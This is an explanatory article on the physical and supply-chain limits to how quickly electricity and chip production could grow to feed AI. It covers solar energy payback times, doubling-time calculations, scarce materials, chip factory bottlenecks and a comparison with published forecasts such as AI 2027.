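Short copper cables carry the electricity to a converter in the middle of each hectare. The converter raises the voltage so that a long-distance line needs less aluminium. For storage, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. They return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium batteries, but they take much less energy to make. One of their catalysts has so far lasted only hundreds of hours in tests.

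The next table shows how many days the system would have to run to pay back the energy in each part.

| Distance from panels to user | Panels | Wiring and converters | Storage | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next to each other | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 km | 1.8 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| 3,000 km | 2.3 | 23.8 | 2.2 | 28.4 |

Long power lines take more energy to build than the panels and batteries together. A data centre beside the panels would avoid most of this energy use. With a 1,000 km line, batteries also reduce the total energy needed for construction. Without them, the line has to carry the full output at noon and nothing at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium, and the payback time rises to 12.3 days.

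If manufacturers could make every material with the theoretical minimum of energy, the 10.4 days would fall to 3.4. Reducing the weight of the system helps far more than reaching that minimum.

### From ten days to a growth rate

A payback time of 10.4 days limits growth to 365 ÷ 10.4 = 35 a year, or one doubling a week. Delays between spending the energy and generating power lower this limit, because the energy could have gone into something that was already helping the economy to expand. At a growth rate of *g* a day, spending the energy *d* days before a system starts generating multiplies the effective energy requirement by e^(*gd*). In the 1,000 km design, builders spend the energy an average of 2.4 days before the system starts, which lowers the limit from 35 to 29 a year.

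The average delay is so short because Binder assumes that neighbouring factories pass materials on immediately and robots install the finished equipment at once. Refining copper takes a week, but copper accounts for little of the energy. For about two thirds of the energy, the delay is the one or two days it takes for robots to install the equipment and for the sun to rise.

Building the factories that make solar panels also takes energy. In a slow-growing economy, this adds little to the energy needed per panel, because each factory makes panels for decades. In an economy growing quickly at a rate *g*, the average factory is only 1/*g* old, so the energy used to build it has been spread over far fewer panels.

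An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes 2.6 terajoules to build and makes 810 tonnes of aluminium a year, which take about 62 terajoules to produce. It has to run for almost 16 days before it has put as much energy into aluminium as went into the cell. Binder makes similar estimates for 36 processes and finds that factories add 154*g* days to the payback time. The growth limit is 1 divided by the payback time, so:

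*g* = 1/(10.4 + 154*g*), or 154*g*² + 10.4*g* = 1

The solution is 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year. At that rate, factories add a little over eight days to the 10.4.

| What the calculation includes | Growth limit (per year) | Doubling time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the power system only | 35 | 7 |
| The same, with supply delays | 29 | 9 |
| Energy in the power system and factories | 20 | 13 |
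| The same, with all delays | 16 | 16 |

The last row includes the time needed to build the factories, which Claude estimated at two or three weeks for most and up to five weeks for the hottest furnaces. That would be far faster than current construction, as even robot factories in China take at least six to nine months to build. If each factory took six months and builders spent the energy evenly over that time, the same method would give a doubling time of about a month. If each took a year, the doubling time would be about seven weeks.

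The factories may also need more equipment than Binder's designs allow for. If they needed as much equipment per dollar of output as American industry had in 2017, the doubling time would be 32 days, not counting delays.

### What the sixteen days mean

The energy calculation gives a minimum doubling time of 16 days for this design. This is not a forecast of how fast electricity supply will grow, because Binder allows for decades of engineering advances and the system would have to use all its electricity for expansion, leaving none for AI or other uses.

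The short payback time would matter more in practice at slower growth rates. To double its electricity supply once a year, an economy using this design would need only about 2% of its output for expansion, compared with 69% for a system with a payback time of one year. If the real system took ten times as much energy to build, the share would still be only about 20%, so energy would be a minor obstacle to yearly doubling, and construction times and machinery would matter more.

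The limit for one industry can also be far above what the whole economy can achieve. With today's energy sources, Binder's payback times would allow each industry on its own to grow at a rate of 9 per year or more, but the economy as a whole can reach only 1.15 per year because all the industries have to expand together. If energy were free, the economy's rate would rise only to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months.

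Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to slow growth much but is less sure about robots, vehicles and computer chips. These need long supply chains and many precise manufacturing steps, so their limits are harder to work out from basic physics. Even with plenty of electricity, a shortage of parts such as robot joints could still slow growth.

### Scarce elements and worn-out film

The new panels need iodine, caesium and lead for the perovskite. Binder estimates that an average supply of 18,000 GW, close to the world's total energy use today including fuels, would require 1.6 million tonnes of iodine and 60,000 tonnes of caesium. Known reserves are 6.3 million tonnes of iodine and at most 190,000 tonnes of caesium, so both would run out at an average supply of 60,000–70,000 GW.

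Engineers might find ways round shortages of iodine and caesium. Seawater contains far more iodine than known reserves do, though extracting it would cost more, and other perovskites may not need caesium. Copper reserves would last until electricity supply reached about a million gigawatts.

These figures cover the material needed to build the system once. If the panels lasted a year and nobody recycled them, keeping 18,000 GW running would use up the caesium reserves in about three years and the iodine reserves in about four. Mines would also have to expand quickly. The world produces a little over 30,000 tonnes of iodine a year, so producing the first 1.6 million tonnes would take about fifty years at today's rate.

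Replacing all the film each year would take only about 3% of the system's electricity, but it would produce a lot of waste. A steady gigawatt needs about 37 square kilometres of film, which becomes 3,700 tonnes of waste a year, including some 60 tonnes of lead. Supplying all of today's electricity this way would produce about 12 million tonnes of old film a year. That is a few percent of the world's current plastic waste, but it would contain roughly 200,000 tonnes of lead. Wind and hail could also tear the film before anyone collected it. Once growth slowed, durable panels would make more sense.

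### Room to improve

*The industrial explosion* estimates how quickly robot production could accelerate as producers gain experience. In most of the industries it lists, costs halve after one to ten doublings of production, and in the economy as a whole they halve after three. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

Applied to electricity, the same estimate gives a doubling time longer than two weeks. Shortening the doubling time from one year to 16 days means halving it about four and a half times. If each halving takes three doublings of supply, supply would have to double 13 or 14 times. But Binder calculates that covering all the world's land with solar panels would provide about 6 million GW, roughly 1,800 times today's average electricity use, so supply could double only about 11 times.

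If each halving took three doublings of supply, the doubling time would still be about a month when the land ran out. If each took five, the doubling time would be almost three months at that point. If each took one, the doubling time would fall to 16 days after only five doublings. AI researchers might also develop the lighter system without waiting for experience to build up, since much of the work is designing and testing small samples.

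### Comparisons with living things

Living things already copy themselves quickly. *The industrial explosion* notes that some bacteria double in hours. A fruit fly takes a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In ideal conditions, a pair could therefore become about 200 adults in eight days, a doubling time of little more than a day. Rats, which are stronger and have more complex brains, can double in about six weeks.

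Davidson and Hadshar use these examples to suggest that robot doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, and treat this as an upper bound on speed. Fast-breeding animals show that such speed is possible, but they can't set an upper bound, because a machine might reproduce faster, much as aeroplanes fly faster than any bird.

The animals also have an easier task than an industrial economy. Flies and rats eat food that plants have already made, so they don't have to build their own energy supply, and they don't make steel, power lines or computer chips. Some algae capture their own energy from sunlight and double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they can't generate electricity, form large solid structures or send energy over long distances.

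Nanotechnology might combine the fast reproduction of small organisms with the abilities of machines. Davidson and Hadshar expect very small machines to copy themselves faster than larger ones, partly because they have more surface for their weight and can take in materials more quickly. Nobody has built machines like this that could make a wide range of products.

Binder expects doubling times to remain in the range of weeks if such machines store electricity overnight and send it across a country, because the batteries and power lines would face the same physical limits. If the machines instead used solar power where they collected it and stopped at night, the thickness of the panels would be the main limit, and Binder can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

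## How fast the whole loop could run

A new power plant adds no computing power for AI until it supplies a data centre full of working chips. Constructing the data centre rarely adds much delay, because developers can build it at the same time as the power plant, and even the largest data centres take under two years. Installing the chips is quicker still. Crews mount servers in racks, connect them to power, cooling and each other, and test them. xAI did this for 100,000 chips within the 122 days it spent on its Memphis site.

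Chips can cause a much longer delay if factories have to expand to make them. An advanced chip factory costs $10–25 billion and takes two to four years to build, according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, an essay by an engineer at one of Samsung's American factories. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do all office work on a computer.) The factory's most important machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Each costs about $300 million and takes seven to nine months to assemble and set up. A silicon wafer then goes through thousands of steps, which can take months. Finally, another plant joins the chips to stacks of fast memory, a step called advanced packaging.

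Chips also cost far more than the electricity supply. At $50–60 billion per gigawatt of data centres, doubling AI's capacity from 30 GW would cost about $1.7 trillion. The next doubling would cost $3.3 trillion. The third would cost $6.6 trillion, which is more than all private investment in the United States today.

### Would chips run short before power?

One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* raised the possibility of a chip shortage and was not sure that even a huge increase in spending could expand chip making fast enough. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. Binder added that if chip factories take longer to build than other factories, the economy can make up for it by building more of them.

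He is confident because, in the fast-growing economy he describes, data centres account for only 0.5% of output, and each server does the mental work of 130 people while drawing about 12 kilowatts. Replacing all 160 million American employees would therefore take 1.2 million servers and 15 GW, not much more than the 10 GW or so that AI already uses in the United States. But if replacing a worker took ten times as much computing, the servers would need 150 GW, almost a third of the country's average electricity use, and cost about $5 trillion. Either result is possible because the figure of 130 is so uncertain.

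The speed of the loop also depends on what the chips are for. An automated economy needs enough AI to run its factories and robots. AI companies may want far more than that for research and their customers, and chip production would then have to keep up with the new power plants.

Only the most advanced chips depend on EUV machines, so factories using older processes could expand more easily. But older chips do less computing per watt. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, chips five years behind need more than five times as much electricity for the same work, so using them to ease a chip shortage would make a power shortage worse.

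### What chip makers can add

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025) studied the chip supply chain for AI 2027, a widely read scenario in which AI overtakes human researchers within a few years. Dean expected packaging and memory to limit growth in AI chip production to about 65% a year through 2027. Wafers would not be the limit at first, because AI chips took at most 3% of TSMC's capacity on the processes they use in 2023, and even with yearly doubling they would take no more than about 40% by 2027. After 2027, Dean expected wafer supply to slow growth to about 25% a year, which doubles production every three years.

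Analysts disagree about which shortage matters most now. Linglan Wang of Gartner says a lack of power is already constraining AI, according to Tom's Hardware. Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, thinks on-site generation can get round that problem. According to LongPort, he expects the ultimate limit after 2028 to be ASML, which makes fewer than 100 EUV machines a year. He also says Nvidia has secured most of the available advanced chip and memory capacity, which leaves competitors such as Google and Amazon short, according to Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

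Chip makers are responding to the demand. The investor newsletter *Weekly AI Bottleneck Intelligence* reports that ASML plans to expand and TSMC has raised its spending plans, and that power and permits are becoming harder to get. So far, much of the chip industry's growth comes from higher prices. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* puts growth in the whole chip market at only 11% in constant dollars and describes growth in chip-making equipment as low.

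The Samsung engineer doubts that AI could speed this up much. The essay estimates that AI working at ten times human speed, even with capable humanoid robots, would raise growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to only 17–18% over the next two or three years. Engineers at a new factory have to run real wafers, find defects, adjust the process and try again, which has usually taken one to two years. Robots would add little because machines already do almost everything except repairs.

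The engineer calls this estimate a guess and would reconsider if ASML's output rose from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years. The estimate covers too short a period to include Forethought's main example of hardware feedback, in which robots mine the materials for chips and build and run the factories. Robots could eventually expand ASML's suppliers too, but the first new factories would still take years.

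### Taking a larger share of the electricity

AI's electricity use can grow faster than total supply as long as AI keeps taking a larger share. Suppose AI starts with 2% of a country's electricity and doubles its use every year. With no new power plants, its share reaches 64% after five years, and a sixth doubling would need more electricity than the country has. Worldwide, AI's share is 0.5%, so seven doublings would bring it to 64%.

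Expanding the total supply at the same time does not postpone this limit for long. If supply doubles every four years and AI's use still doubles every year, AI's share rises from 2% to 64% in a little under seven years instead of five. After that, AI's use can grow hardly any faster than the total supply.

AI companies could afford to outbid many other electricity users, since power generation is only about 7% of a data centre's cost, according to *Thoughts on the AI buildout*. An aluminium smelter uses about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne of metal. If it bought electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour and resold it at $200, it would make a profit of $2,400 for every tonne it didn't produce, which is close to what aluminium often sells for. Smelters in the north-western United States shut down and resold their power during the electricity crisis of 2000–2001. But an AI company that bought the electricity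 of smelters, steel mills and solar factories would slow the construction of its own future power supply.

Voters may object well before prices stop AI companies. Data centres already use more than a quarter of Virginia's electricity and about a fifth of Ireland's, but Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting most new data centres around Dublin. American towns began voting for limits when AI still used only about 2% of the country's electricity.

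Location matters too. If a factory in Ohio gives up electricity, little of it can reach a data centre in Texas, because few lines connect the Texas grid to its neighbours. A data centre could take over a nearby closed smelter's grid connection, but the number of such sites is limited.

Three doublings of AI's share of US electricity, from 2% to 16%, look achievable. AI would then use an average of about 77 GW, 67 GW more than now. That increase is a little less than the 76 GW of room that Norris and colleagues found on the existing grid, which is close to an upper limit. Two more doublings, to 64%, would mean taking electricity from homes and most of industry, which no elected government is likely to allow.

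### Steady growth and acceleration

Once AI's share stops rising, its growth depends on how quickly total supply doubles. Suppose the first doubling takes four years, the second two, the third one, and each later doubling half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to eight years (4 + 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 8), so in theory supply becomes infinite at the end of the eighth year. In practice, doubling times would stop falling when they reached some physical limit, such as the one set by energy payback time.

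If doubling times settle at one year instead, growth is extremely fast but steady, and supply reaches 8 times its original size after seven years, 16 times after eight and 64 times after ten.

Binder's model of the years after full automation follows the second pattern, with doubling times that settle at a little over a year. To keep accelerating, the economy would need technology that kept making power plants and robots easier to build.

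The next table starts from a doubling time of one year and uses the estimate in *The industrial explosion* of one to five doublings before the growth rate doubles. It stops at 11 doublings, roughly when solar panels would cover all the world's land, and keeps the doubling time at or above Binder's minimum of 16 days.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Years until supply is 32 times as large | Years until supply has doubled 11 times |
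|---|---|---|
| Growth rate never rises | 5 | 11 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Acceleration does little to shorten the first 32-fold increase unless the growth rate rises after almost every doubling. The evidence for such a rapid rise is weak. Davidson and Hadshar cite an estimate by the investment firm ARK Invest that the cost of robots halves with each doubling of production, but ARK does not provide its raw data. Improvements would also have less time to spread as growth got faster. If supply doubles every month and engineers need a year to test a new solar panel, the result comes too late to help with the next doubling.

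### Three cases

How soon extra power reaches AI depends on who does the building. The table gives rough assumptions, in months, based on current building times. Each column starts on the day AI or robots can do the work described. The table also assumes that approvals and grid connections cause no delay.

| Step | AI helps human builders | Robots do half the work | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
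| Build factories for robots and machinery | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Build factories for power equipment | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Make the equipment and build the power plant | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| Install and test the chips | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total if chips are available | 45 | 47 | 19 |
| Total if chip makers need new factories | 51 | 55 | 27 |

For the last row, a chip factory takes 36, 30 or 12 months to build in the three cases, then another 12, 10 or 8 months to start producing chips in volume. Builders work on the factory while the power equipment and power plant are being built. In all three cases, the power would be ready before the chips.

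When AI helps human builders, most of the delay comes from expanding the equipment factories, though existing factories could produce some of the extra equipment sooner by adding shifts. If AI doubled the output of the whole supply chain, in line with the gains researchers have measured so far, world electricity supply would grow by 2,200 TWh a year instead of the 1,100 TWh the IEA forecasts. The extra 1,100 TWh is an average of 126 GW. If a quarter of that went to AI, its supply would grow by about 31 GW a year. That is enough to double AI's supply from 30 GW in one year, but only half of what it would need to double again the next year.

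Adding more AI would then help less and less, because each builder can do only a limited amount of work. The loop would raise the rate of construction, but that rate would eventually level off. World supply would double in about 15 years, compared with 26 years if supply kept growing by 1,100 TWh a year.

Gradual robot labour does not bring the first extra power any sooner, because manufacturers have to make the robots first, but it speeds up construction later. Suppose robots do half of the work when the first extra plants open, and the share left for people halves every two years after that. The same number of people could then build twice as many plants every two years, and world supply would double in a little over nine years. As before, this assumes that people can move to whatever jobs remain, and also that mines and factories can provide the materials.

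Under full automation, the first extra power could reach AI in about a year and a half, or a little over two years if chips were short. A 55-month wait for a grid connection, the recent US median, would almost triple the shorter delay. The first few plants would add little power. By Binder's figures, doubling the whole US electricity supply would take four to five years, and doubling it again about two more.

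If the whole world expanded its electricity supply at that pace and AI received a quarter of what the first doubling added, AI would gain about 815 GW of average power. At today's prices, the data centres needed to use it would cost more than $40 trillion, over a third of the world's yearly output. AI could use that much electricity only if robots also made chips far cheaper.

### Do published scenarios fit these delays?

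For the next year or so, AI 2027's forecast is high but not far from other estimates. The table gives power in gigawatts.

| Forecast | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean, AI data centres worldwide | 15 | 29 | 62 |
| Gartner, AI servers alone, yearly average | 11 | 20 | 29 |
| Goldman Sachs, all American data centres | 31 | – | 66 |

Gartner's figures, which Tom's Hardware gives in terawatt-hours, are lower than Dean's, partly because they leave out cooling and other equipment. They also grow more slowly, by 84% in 2026 and 47% in 2027, while Dean's roughly double each year.

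Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) gives a forecast closer to that of Dean, who expects about 50 GW of AI data centres in the United States by the end of 2027. TechRadar's *The new battle ground for scaling and protecting margins* reports that AI accounts for 36% of American data centre power, which would mean that ordinary data centres used about 20 GW of Goldman's starting figure of 31 GW. If their use stays the same, Goldman's forecast leaves 46 GW for AI in 2027. But Goldman expects only 50–60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years to open on time.

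Dean also expects the leading AI company to use about 10 GW by the end of 2027. In the available part of the schedule in Epoch AI's *Frontier data center power*, the largest site is a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin that should reach 2.3 GW in May 2028. The leading company would need more than four sites of that size several months earlier.

This growth comes from ordinary orders and a rising share of existing electricity, and none of it requires AI to speed up construction. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work, so its similar approach is not independent support. DNV (2026) expects data centre power to grow exponentially at first, then steeply but more linearly.

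AI 2027's timeline becomes much harder to reconcile with building times once superintelligence arrives. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander explains the reasoning using Ford's Willow Run factory, which during the Second World War was making a bomber an hour three years after the government's request. AI 2027 assumes that superintelligent AI could convert industry in one year, given plenty of money, government support, existing car factories and special economic zones with few regulations. Alexander admits he is sceptical of this.

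Converting a car factory in a year is possible if it already has suitable buildings, machines and workers. Getting a large amount of new electricity in that time is much less likely. Even the full-automation case above takes 19 months to deliver its first extra power.

*AI 2040*, a later scenario from AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Even with the delay, the economy roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

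A reader quotes a footnote in which world GDP grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, doubling every 16 months, despite limits on robot production. If electricity took 4.3 years to double after full automation, 2.3 years to double again and 1.5 years for each later doubling, it would grow only about 16-fold in a decade. A 200-fold increase in GDP would therefore need much less electricity per dollar of output, much better technology, or a lot of construction before 2030.

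Dean's later scenario, *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fits the delays better, though Dean wrote it in three days and says it is not very well researched. In it, a shortage of power and skilled builders slows the United States, partly because turbine makers plan two to three years ahead and keep underestimating demand. In 2028, American AI companies build more computing capacity abroad than at home. By 2032, China is making 100 million robots a year, many of which work in construction. But from 2031 to 2034, in the branch where AI improves more slowly, chip production only doubles each year in China and grows 1.6-fold a year in the West.
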